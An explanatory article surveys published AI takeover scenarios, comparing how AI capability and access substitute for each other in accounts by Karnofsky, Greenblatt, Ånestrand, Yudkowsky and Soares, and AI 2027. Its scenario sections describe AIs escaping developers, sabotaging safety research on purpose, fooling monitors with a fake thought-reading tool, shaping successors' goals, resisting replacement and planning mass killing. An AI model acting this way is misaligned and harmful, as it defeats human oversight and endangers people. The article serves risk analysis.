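# AI takeover scenarios with moderately superhuman AI and partial delegation

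## How capability and access substitute for each other in an AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the human future against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes the best-known version, in which a single machine rapidly becomes far more intelligent than any person in a world otherwise much like today's.

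In some takeover scenarios, the AI systems are about as good as human experts, or somewhat better, and people have already delegated a large share of research, software development and administration to them. People still do much of the work and keep some control. Whether such systems could take over depends on how capable they are and how much they can already access, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

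### The main terms

Takeover is a narrower idea than "loss of control", the phrase most policy documents use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is a fairly low bar. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, points out that on a loose reading even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails qualifies. Takeover is the extreme case, in which the loss is permanent. Suppose that AI agents run a country's power grid and military supply lines, ignore an order to shut down and lock out every administrator. This is a disaster but not a takeover if engineers get back in after a week; it is a takeover if no one ever does, even if everyone goes on living in comfort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*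 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats permanent disempowerment as distinct from extinction and compatible with material prosperity.

Moderately superhuman AI matches or somewhat exceeds the best human experts in most computer-based work. Such a system might find the flaws in a bank's software faster than the best security team, but be unable to work out a new class of weapon from textbooks in a weekend. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes much the same middle level as the point where AI begins to modestly exceed human ability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. It argues that this level matters because the deadline for learning to manage systems smarter than people falls at the start of this period, well before godlike AI arrives.

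Under partial delegation, AI does a large share of the work in important institutions, while people still do some of it and hold some of the controls. In a ministry, for example, AI agents might draft the regulations, vet the contractors and run the computer network, while officials sign the documents and technicians look after the servers. People have not yet lost control of such a ministry. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not show that people have lost control, as long as they keep real decision rights, can replace the systems and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

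Access covers the computers, accounts, money, machines, weapons and decisions that an AI can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, distinguishes between the importance of the system that the AI works on (criticality), the channels through which the AI can affect the world (access in a narrower sense) and the actions that people have authorised (permissions). For example, an AI that does the purchasing for a hospital works on a critical system, has an internet connection and supplier accounts, and may spend up to a certain sum without a signature. If it steals the payroll password, that also counts as access, even though nobody authorised it.

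The decisive step in a scenario is the point after which people could no longer regain control, and it may come long before any open conflict. For example, AI systems that write most of the code at an AI developer might build into the next model a hidden tendency to serve those systems' goals. Armies and agencies then adopt the new model, and open conflict follows two years later. The outcome would already have been settled by then, perhaps when the company retired the last model it could have trusted to check the others. In other scenarios, no single day is decisive. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts an older picture, in which control is lost when a system crosses a threshold, with a newer one, in which dependence accumulates and human participation gradually declines. There may still be a point of no return in the newer picture, but nobody living through it could date it.

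### The trade-off

An AI confined to one laboratory server, without money or allies, would need enormous ability to take over. It would have to escape, find more computers, earn or steal money, deceive or recruit people, and then defeat every government that noticed, and it would provoke opposition almost at once. Scenarios at this laboratory-escape end of the range therefore depend heavily on superintelligence.

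The opposite extreme is a fully automated civilisation, in which AI systems run the factories, power stations, banks and armies, and people live off the proceeds. The AIs would need almost no skill at conquest, because they could stop following orders and nobody would have the means to make them obey.

In the intermediate scenarios, the AIs start with substantial access but need to gain the rest, because people have not handed them everything and they lack powers that no human organisation has. The settings vary. *AI 2027* begins inside an AI company, while Paul Christiano's stories concern AI spread through the whole economy.

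*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or it might be a malfunction. Because this state includes systems that could gain access on their own, capability can substitute for access. For example, an AI that can break into a data centre at will poses nearly the same risk as one that already has an account there.

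Capability and access can substitute for each other only up to a point. An AI that controlled every system in a country but couldn't plan would cause accidents rather than a takeover. A brilliant AI could do nothing if its computer had no connection to anything and it had nobody to talk to. Capability and access also tend to rise together, because people give more work and more authority to systems that do the work well. It is therefore odd to assume that a highly capable AI would lack access for years, unless somebody is deliberately withholding it.

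In their 2021 comparison of the main takeover scenarios, Sammy Martin and Sam Clarke present two intuitions about how far capability can substitute for access, without claiming to settle which is right. The economic intuition is that an actor needs a substantial fraction of the world's resources, measured in something like output or computing power, before it can overpower the rest of the world. The historical intuition is that people have come very close after starting with far less. Adolf Hitler commanded a negligible share of global resources in 1920, and within twenty years he had a large state and an army behind him. On the historical view, a somewhat superhuman AI might need only a modest foothold. But Hitler had millions of willing human followers and took two decades in full public view, so his example supports a slow political route much better than a quick technical one.

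### Seven scenarios compared

Martin and Clarke's analysis is still a useful map of the assumptions. They took seven published scenarios and described each by four characteristics:

- crucial decisions, the identifiable human choices without which the takeover would not happen;
- competitive pressures, the strength of the incentives to keep deploying AI despite the danger;
- takeover capabilities, the abilities that the AIs must have to carry it through;
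- the "hackability" of alignment, by which they mean how far people can correct bad behaviour with one short-term fix after another.

The table condenses their reading. Its wording on starting positions is a paraphrase, since the original treats these under capabilities.

| Scenario | Where the AIs start | Capability needed for takeover | What people must get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (one sudden superintelligence) | Almost nothing; may have to escape | Defeat everyone from a standing start | Building it, and perhaps releasing it |
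| Soft takeoff leading to decisive advantage | The resources of one leading project | Very high: must beat humanity and rival AIs | Letting one project pull far ahead |
| Flash economy | Whole industries, within months | Enough to finish from a strong position | Sharing or leaking the key breakthrough |
| Production Web | Companies and factories across the economy | Enough to finish from a strong position | Years of deployment despite obvious warnings |
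| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Much of the economy, including factories and drones | Enough to seize sensors and defeat resistance | Answering each small disaster with a patch |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Wide deployment | Enough to win after a war or other shock | Continued deployment through worsening disasters |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Wide and growing deployment | None; there is no overt seizure | Automating on a large scale, ignoring early signs |

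Scenarios further down the table generally require weaker AI capabilities but stronger assumptions in the last column. Martin and Clarke make both observations explicitly. AIs that already work throughout the economy start from a much stronger position than a machine that begins alone, so they can succeed with weaker takeover capabilities. But a slow scenario needs an explanation of why people keep using misaligned systems through years of visible accidents and attempted repairs. Fast scenarios don't need one because people have no time to respond. Slow scenarios have to assume strong competitive pressure and a poor human response, and the more warnings a scenario includes, the stronger the pressure it has to assume.

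Whether pressure of that strength is believable largely depends on the precedent. States with nuclear weapons did not use them in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage, which suggests caution. Fossil fuels suggest the reverse, because the world kept burning them long after the first plausible evidence of climate change. Martin and Clarke think the right comparison depends on when the damage comes and who is harmed. If profits come early while the damage comes late and falls on other people, AI will look more like fossil fuels. A company has a strong reason to be careful if its own systems would turn against it within a month.

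A slow takeover also depends on hackability, the extent to which short-term fixes work. The danger is greatest when fixes work on weaker systems, which builds people's confidence, and then fail on stronger ones. If fixes always worked, people could correct the systems as they went and no takeover would happen. If fixes never worked, early and frequent failures might frighten people into stopping. A slow scenario therefore assumes that the difficulty of the problem falls within a certain range, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

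Two of Martin and Clarke's further scenarios show how factors besides capability and access can affect a takeover. In one, an AI barely ahead of its rivals takes over because it is exceptionally skilled at one thing, such as manipulation or cyberattack. In the other, a series of disasters caused by earlier AI weakens governments so much that later systems can take over with less capability or access, which means the state of human defences matters as much as anything about the AI.

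The 2021 analysis is a best guess about what other writers had meant, and it contains no measurements. It is useful because it helps writers see when a scenario with less capable AIs assumes that they have more access, and vice versa. Scenarios in the middle need AIs capable enough to turn partial access into full control, and people who have granted a lot of access and then react too late.

### Five questions for every scenario

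*A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of the discussion is superficial and overlooks practical obstacles. Five questions help identify those obstacles.

1. How capable are the AIs at the decisive step? Many stories open with systems at human level and close with a superintelligence. What counts is the level at the moment when people lost the ability to recover, which may come well before the spectacular part.

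2. How many copies run, and how fast? A copy is one running instance of a model. *Intermediate Superintelligence* estimates that AIs might be several times as productive as people of equal intelligence, because they do not tire and because a team can clone whichever member has the expertise it lacks. The same essay expects diminishing returns from a million Einsteins, who would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments to finish.

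3. What access did people grant, and what did the AIs seize? Granted access rests on human decisions that somebody could have made differently. Seizing it takes skill, and every theft is a chance to get caught.

4. Which AIs act together? Collusion, in which AI agents work together against the instructions or interests of the people they serve, is another substitute for individual ability. Martin and Clarke note that AIs with similar goals, or a talent for cooperation, could pool what they have and win at a lower level of individual capability. A story that needs agents from rival companies to cooperate asks for more than one that needs copies of a single model to do so.

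5. What do the AIs still need people for? Somebody has to mine the copper, repair the transformers and staff the chip plants. AIs that lose their human workforce before they can replace it may destroy themselves, and how far off that independence lies is the subject of Ajeya Cotra's automation milestones.

The answers constrain one another. A scenario with few copies and little granted access needs very capable AIs. If the AIs depend on human labour, the scenario also needs a reason for people to keep working.

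### What a scenario can show

A detailed scenario can show that a path to takeover is coherent, meaning that each event could plausibly follow from the one before. It also shows what the path requires, which others can then check. If a scenario depends on AI agents being able to pass messages unobserved, for example, researchers can test whether they can. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of this kind, which measure how often and under what conditions models use particular abilities to undermine control. It adds that results on single components are not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

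A scenario cannot show how probable its path is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes scenario planning, which works out how a risk could materialise, from forecasting, which estimates what will happen. Sienicki and Sienicki add that each link in a pathway needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI can escape from a test environment is little evidence that it could survive outside, and even less that it could run a power station.

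Each detail added to a takeover story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the whole story is true only if every detail is. A story with six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 26% chance of happening. A seventh such step lowers that to 21%. Yet readers tend to find a story more believable when it includes names, dates and plausible officials.

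The overall risk may not be small even if each scenario is improbable, because many different paths can lead to a takeover. The steps within a scenario are also correlated. If competition drives companies to deploy a model too early, it will probably also drive them to ignore the first accident, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent gives too low a figure. Martin and Clarke suggest a more useful test, which is to change the human decisions one at a time and see whether the takeover still happens. Scenarios that survive most of these changes deserve more attention than those that one official could prevent by behaving sensibly.

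They also cite a survey that gives some idea of how much the published stories leave out. In it, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that an existential catastrophe from AI had occurred and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16% to the single superintelligence, 34% to Christiano's two "What failure looks like" scenarios combined, 26% to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter or so to "other".

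## Large numbers of human-level AIs acting from outside

AIs no more capable than skilled people could still be dangerous if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky takes Bostrom's superintelligence scenario seriously but argues that the danger doesn't depend on it. He supposes that each AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed.

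### The argument and its arithmetic

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but is cheap for a user to run. Whoever trains the first human-level AI therefore already has the machines to run a huge number of copies. Those copies can earn money to rent more machines, and they can research how to run more copies on each machine, so their population grows. If each copy has the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader, their combined economy might eventually match the human one, and people would then face opponents who rival them in both numbers and resources.

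The size of the initial population comes from one division:

copies that can run for a year = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP per year. The computing power used for training could therefore run roughly 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

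Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power future AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says the report's central assumptions would give an even larger population.

The result is a total amount of running time, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took four months, the same machines could run nearly a billion copies at once. A copy also works all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time worker, so at equal speed each copy would do the work of about four people.

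The weak point in Karnofsky's population estimate is the assumption about how much computing power each AI needs. He wrote before reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer. An agent may also attempt a task several times and have other copies check the result. If all this means that one human-equivalent worker needs a hundred times as much computing power, the population is a hundred times smaller.

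| Computing power to run one copy | Copies that can run for a year | Comparable in size to |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (Karnofsky's figure) | 320 million | 6% of the world's working-age population |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | The workforce of France |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | The US armed forces with reserves |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | One very large company |

In the bottom row, the AIs can no longer win through numbers alone. A company of 320,000 tireless experts would be formidable, but it would have to outwit the rest of the world, which requires each copy to be more capable.

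### What a copy costs in 2026

Nobody has yet built the AI in Karnofsky's calculation, but researchers have made similar estimates for real hardware. In a study for the research institute Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers. The estimate, which Epoch AI calls speculative, counts only work on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. Such estimates depend heavily on how a worker is defined. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts only agents that could work a 40-hour week without waiting for instructions, and warns that the world's hardware could probably support far fewer of them than most people think.

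Researchers disagree about whether capable agents are becoming more expensive to employ. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates an hourly wage for AI by dividing what it costs to do a task by the hours a person would need. He finds moderate evidence that this wage is rising exponentially at the frontier. But an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that the ratio of AI cost to human cost on a task has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that the models can complete doubles about every three months.

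If Ord is right, the first AIs able to do a senior engineer's job may be scarce and expensive. Redwood's findings suggest that an AI able to do the job at all will usually do it cheaply. But part of Redwood's evidence covers only tasks that models already complete, and the first month-long projects AIs complete might not follow the same pattern.

Once AI reaches a given level of ability, the price of that ability falls quickly. In Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Emberson and Roodman estimate that prices have fallen about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, since 2023. If the cost of a human-level agent fell at that rate, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many agents in less than two years. Budgets are growing too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million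 in all of 2023.

The price trend comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which are very different from running a business for a year. Still, it suggests that Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies on the first day is too high for systems that reason at length, though the population could reach that size a year or two later. People would have that time to learn what the systems do and to decide how many to run.

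### Escaping the off switch

AIs on a company's servers can run only as long as the company keeps the servers on. In Karnofsky's main version, they behave well while businesses and governments deploy them more and more widely. A few are caught stealing or exploiting security holes, but people keep using the rest. The others wait until a general revolt has a chance of succeeding, much as a discontented population may avoid hopeless local uprisings.

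Before an open conflict, the AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers, do research and build military equipment without interference. They might recruit people through promises, deception or blackmail, and have those people rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might occupy a company's data centre while convincing its staff that they were doing profitable work. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory or offer their services to a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, other states might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Reaching that point would be the decisive step, and it could happen while people were still arguing about how serious the threat was.

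Karnofsky thinks that keeping human-level AI scarce would not remove the danger, because plenty of computing power would still be available to rent. He describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that broke into a few servers could copy itself, find human helpers and make money, and outsiders might mistake the operation for a trading firm renting machines.

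However, the figure of 300 million copies doesn't fit an escape very well, because it assumes that the copies run on the machines that trained the model. AIs acting from outside have only the computing power they can rent, steal or secretly occupy. With 1% of the developer's computing power, they could run about 3 million copies if each needed as much as Karnofsky assumes, and only about 30,000 if each needed a hundred times as much. They would have to grow from this small base while people tried to reduce their numbers. Governments could also keep unauthorised AIs away from most of the chip supply, and could tighten control with each new generation of chips.

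### Rival states and a million new employees

Karnofsky says little about the politics of the years before 2036, which could change the outcome. At the 2021 price of about a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, his training run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price halved every two and a half to four years, the run would still cost between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. Governments take an interest in projects of that size even when companies can pay for them.

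A state that expected a rival to reach human-level AI first would have reasons to steal the technology, cut off the rival's chips or even attack its data centres. The first state to reach it might have six months to two years before others caught up. That state could well use its AI copies for drones, surveillance, cyberwarfare and seizing resources, rather than the scientific research and financial trading that Karnofsky has in mind.

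It is hard to say whether this rivalry makes takeover more or less likely. It could end the first developer's monopoly before the AIs had built up much strength. But a government afraid of sabotage would put its AI in a hardened site with its own power supply and a small, secretive staff, and that site would already have most of the features of an AI headquarters. A rival state rushing to catch up would also have little time to check whether its own system was safe. Karnofsky answers the related objection that many competing AIs would hold one another in check. He argues that if AIs on every side coordinate against people, the relevant comparison is between the AIs' combined strength and humanity's. His answer rests on the large assumption that separate AIs would cooperate.

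Deployment would also be more complicated than the division suggests. A commodity trading firm that suddenly received a million expert employees would have to write their job descriptions, decide who reports to whom and stop teams from undoing each other's work. Many products also require building factories, finding suppliers, running trials and getting regulatory approval, and very fast thinking shortens only some of those steps. A new drug, for example, has typically taken ten to fifteen years to reach patients.

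The problem could be partly solved, because copies could manage other copies, companies would have had years of practice with weaker systems, and some research divides easily into separate pieces. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that 300 million AIs would soon build an economy as large as the human one. It is weaker against the possibility of takeover, which doesn't require hundreds of millions of usefully employed AIs. A much smaller group with a secure site and a shared plan might be enough.

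### The independent industrial base

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described a plan of this sort in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Unlike some of the other takeover routes he lists, it does not require vastly superhuman abilities, such as inventing nanotechnology or persuading people to act wildly against their own interests.

In this scenario, an AI escapes from its developer and runs on outside servers, perhaps staying in contact with a copy that remains inside. It then assembles an independent industrial base, with everything it would need to restart industrial civilisation by itself. Once the base is ready, the AI kills most of humanity, using biological weapons in Greenblatt's version, and relies on the base from then on. Greenblatt thinks AIs "merely fast at human level" could do this in principle if they coordinated extremely well.

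Greenblatt gives two reasons why people have never done anything similar: they don't want to, and a human conspiracy on that scale would have to recruit members who might betray it. Copies of an AI might not face that risk of betrayal, and they could be far more careful about computer security.

The plan is difficult because the AI needs physical access before it attacks, while it is still only about as capable as a human expert and the world around it is working normally. It has to obtain machine tools, power supplies and spare parts where tax inspectors or neighbours might notice. It also needs physical labour, which Greenblatt suggests could come from human loyalists, enslaved survivors or robots. He leaves open how many robots would exist, how many of them people would destroy once they suspected an AI, and how much force would be needed to control the survivors. It is also unclear whether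 such a base could keep running. He thinks the most plausible scenario may be one in which people simply give the AIs everything they need.

In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a story summarised by the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, an AI called U3 finds the missing workforce in criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate. It vaccinates them before releasing engineered diseases, and they then help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. But U3 keeps improving on its developer's own computers, and advanced robots already exist when it strikes. Greenblatt's version requires neither advantage, so we can learn less from the story about what a human-level AI could manage.

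### A million rogue copies

Ånestrand's scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), describes what might happen if AIs escaped in large numbers before any of them was strong enough to take over. It branches off from *AI 2027* and keeps that scenario's fictional American company, OpenBrain. A rogue AI here is one that copies itself from server to server with nobody in control. To do this, it must acquire resources, evade shutdown and cope with new problems, skills that METR (2024), an AI evaluation organisation, calls "autonomous replication and adaptation".

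The first wave begins in mid-2026, after a developer publishes a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. Some people release copies through carelessness and others do it on purpose, often giving them cryptocurrency to start with. About 100,000 are running by November. Of these, 70% are trying to make money, 20% are conducting cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are actively destructive. Governments can't remove them all without closing most of the world's data centres.

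In one timeline discussed on LessWrong, China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, and the United States responds by using Agent-2 for autonomous cyberattacks. Some instances rent servers from a cloud provider, where somebody notices the unusual workload, copies the model and sells access to it. The rogue population reaches about a million that spring and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. It can't grow much further because Agent-2 is too large for more than a few million rogue instances to run, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion.

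These AIs do a lot of harm but come nowhere near taking over. In the early months they hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks on power grids and ports fail. About 3,000 of the first 100,000 are destructive. Most of the rest are trying to make money, and some are campaigning for AI rights. Without a common purpose, even a million human-level AIs act more like many separate criminals than a coordinated force.

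The serious threat in Ånestrand's scenario is a single, more capable system. In October 2027 Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain is about to replace it with a safer model, so it escapes and starts to build a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing their own superintelligence, Consensus-1, and secure hardware that shuts out rogue AIs. Agent-5 faces an opponent with greater resources, and war might destroy both sides, so it negotiates and receives territory in space.

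The story therefore ends in a settlement rather than a takeover. Until then, the rogue AIs act in the physical world mainly through hacked infrastructure and people they have paid, persuaded, deceived or coerced. By the time one of them gains its own territory, the AIs that matter are well beyond moderately superhuman.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a different scenario in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video adaptation, quotes the book's figures. Sable has over a trillion thoughts in that time. If each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all, about as much as five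 million people think in one waking day.

Sable, however, is a single mind. The book compares it to 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to explain why the parts would cooperate. In the video, AI in Context replaced this mind with many separate copies that reason in text, as current models do. They wanted to show that a dangerous scenario needs no great change in how AI works, but their version requires the copies to cooperate.

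During the mathematics run, Sable holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to avoid attracting attention. It escapes, and its instances later break back into Galvanic and tamper with a smaller version of the model that the company is preparing. It also builds a version of itself specialised for biomedicine. Sable then causes a pandemic, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become far more intelligent, and only then remakes the world in ways that leave no room for people.

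Large-scale physical access therefore comes before superintelligence. Sable is already better than the best mathematicians by that point, which puts it at the upper end of moderately superhuman or a little above. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe an AI would need to spend long at this level. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9. The middle of the story shows what an escaped AI might do before it becomes superintelligent, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case for danger doesn't rest on large numbers of human-level AIs.

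### The five questions answered

The AIs in Karnofsky's and Greenblatt's accounts can still be at human level when they gain physical access, while Sable is at the upper edge of the middle range and Agent-5 is beyond it. None of them acts entirely from outside, because every scenario begins with computers or money that people supplied, and the AIs usually need human help again to get from servers to factories and laboratories.

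| Question | Karnofsky's population | Independent industrial base | Rogue replication | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable are the AIs at the decisive step? | Human expert level | Human expert level, but faster | No takeover; most rogues are at human level, Agent-4 and Agent-5 are above it | Better than the best mathematicians, not yet superintelligent |
| How many copies run, and how fast? | 300 million for a year; 3 million if each needs 100 times the computing power | Number unspecified; faster than people | 100,000, rising to 1.7 million | One mind on 200,000 GPUs at first; separate instances and specialised versions later |
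| What access did people grant, and what did the AIs seize? | Granted: jobs across the economy. Seized or bought: a headquarters | Granted: work inside the developer. Seized or bought: outside servers and industry | Granted: start-up money and, at the end, territory in space. Seized or bought: servers | Granted: GPUs for mathematics, then resources in the pandemic. Seized: its escape and entry to Galvanic's systems |
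| Which AIs act together? | AIs around the world, by assumption | Escaped copies, perhaps with one still inside | Small groups, with no common plan | Sable and the versions it controls |
| What do they still need people for? | Renting property and servers, and lending political cover | Physical labour, unless robots can do it | Selling computing power and carrying out paid work | Supplying computing power and physical resources |

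## Takeover that starts inside an AI company

An AI that stays inside its developer already has computers that the company pays to run, while an escaped AI has to find computers, money and human helpers as people hunt for it. If the company has also delegated its research to the AI, the AI can influence the next model's goals. Several writers think delegating research alone is enough to begin a takeover. The AIs do not need factories or armies at first, because the systems they help to build can acquire those later.

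### Why research might come first

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt and the host, Rob Wiblin, discuss why AI companies may automate their own work before anyone else's. The companies understand their own work best. Their staff are among the highest-paid knowledge workers in the world, so an AI that can do those jobs is worth a lot of money. Their executives also expect automated AI research to speed up further AI research, which makes it far more attractive than automating a consultancy's reports.

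A shortage of chips would strengthen the pattern. Greenblatt guesses that OpenAI in 2025 used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Once AIs can do the research, he imagines a fifth going to running the AI workers, three-fifths to experiments and a fifth to training, which leaves almost nothing for customers. He calls these numbers very speculative. If the direction is right, though, an AI company could be almost fully automated while hospitals, ministries and law firms work much as before. Automation elsewhere might even reverse as computing power became more expensive. Greenblatt expects this pattern mainly if progress is fast, and thinks AI would spread more smoothly over a longer period.

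Greenblatt worries that misaligned AIs in such a company could use some of its computing power for their own ends. They would write so much software, so quickly, that the staff might no longer know what the company's computers were running. They could also tamper with the training of later models so that those models served them instead of the company. He adds that people disagree widely about how much the AIs' intelligence would help with a takeover, which also depends on physical things such as missiles.

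### Agent-3 and Agent-4

The most detailed story of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material as a narrative. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their forecast for the first major milestone by another year and a half.

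In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier allows for the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of all progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore means overall progress is only about five times as fast.

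| System | Arrives | Ability | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Better than the best human programmers | 200,000 copies, 30 times human speed | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Each copy better than any human at AI research | 300,000 copies, 50 times human speed | About 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far beyond the best humans at AI research, and quick to learn other fields | 400,000 copies sharing one memory bank | Not given |

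The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers would at thirty times normal speed, which is the work of 1.5 million programmers. Research goes only four times faster, because experiments still need chips and OpenBrain's staff still have to choose which experiments to run. Without the staff, the company would lose half its research speed in June, so delegation is still partial even inside the company.

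OpenBrain lets Agent-3 write, test and release code on its own. Over the following months, executives begin to ask it how to divide the company's resources and how to handle the government. Agent-3 is only mildly misaligned. It tries to produce results that look good to OpenBrain, even when they aren't, but it does not plot against anyone. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public in July.

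Agent-4 is more dangerous. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, except on a narrow range of questions with checkable answers. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for what people want. OpenBrain does not know this and relies on Agent-4 for much of its daily operation and for its cybersecurity. Agent-3 checks every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but understands less and less of it.

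In Ånestrand's branch of the story, Agent-4 escapes. In the original it stays, because an escape would eventually attract attention, while good behaviour brings more responsibility and a chance to design Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they could be wrong about this. Agent-4 might find it too hard to control its successor's goals. A company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty, ineffective fixes, so Agent-4 would lose little by trying. Escaped copies could also act faster, since they wouldn't need human approval.

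### How Agent-4 shapes its successor

Agent-4 faces much the same problem that OpenBrain failed to solve, which is how to make a new AI want what its makers want. It has 300,000 researchers working at sixty times human speed, which amounts to roughly 350,000 years of human research labour each week, although a shortage of chips for experiments limits how much of that labour is useful. OpenBrain has about ten human specialists on the problem, and they cannot fully trust the Agent-3 copies that help them.

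Agent-4 doesn't need to hide most of its work, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very similar to research on making it follow OpenBrain's rules. Agent-4 disguises the rest, and it deliberately does poor work on the few lines of safety research that might expose it. When staff ask for explanations, it gives ones that are needlessly hard to follow. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than trying to copy over all of its own values, because those are a jumble.

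The whole plot depends on this step. If the best human researchers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals, it is odd that Agent-4 can do so within weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that Agent-4 has far more labour and eventually understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as readable code. That may be right, but it assumes that such labour can solve the problem quickly enough. If it cannot, Agent-4 has no loyal successor and has to rely on the considerable influence it already has over one company.

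Agent-3, which tests Agent-4 for OpenBrain, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks. This suggests that the copies had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that look for signs of deception inside the model also raise alarms, but they have raised false alarms before. A whistleblower gives a memo on these findings to the *New York Times* in October 2027, and the government joins the company in an Oversight Committee. Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

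### From the company to the army

Agent-5 arrives in November. Older models are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-4 is on its side and the outdated Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 also supplies a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives correct results in every test and then falsely shows the thoughts to be harmless. The committee is delighted at the prospect of beating China and gives Agent-5 more freedom to develop products, lobby politicians and help with defence research.

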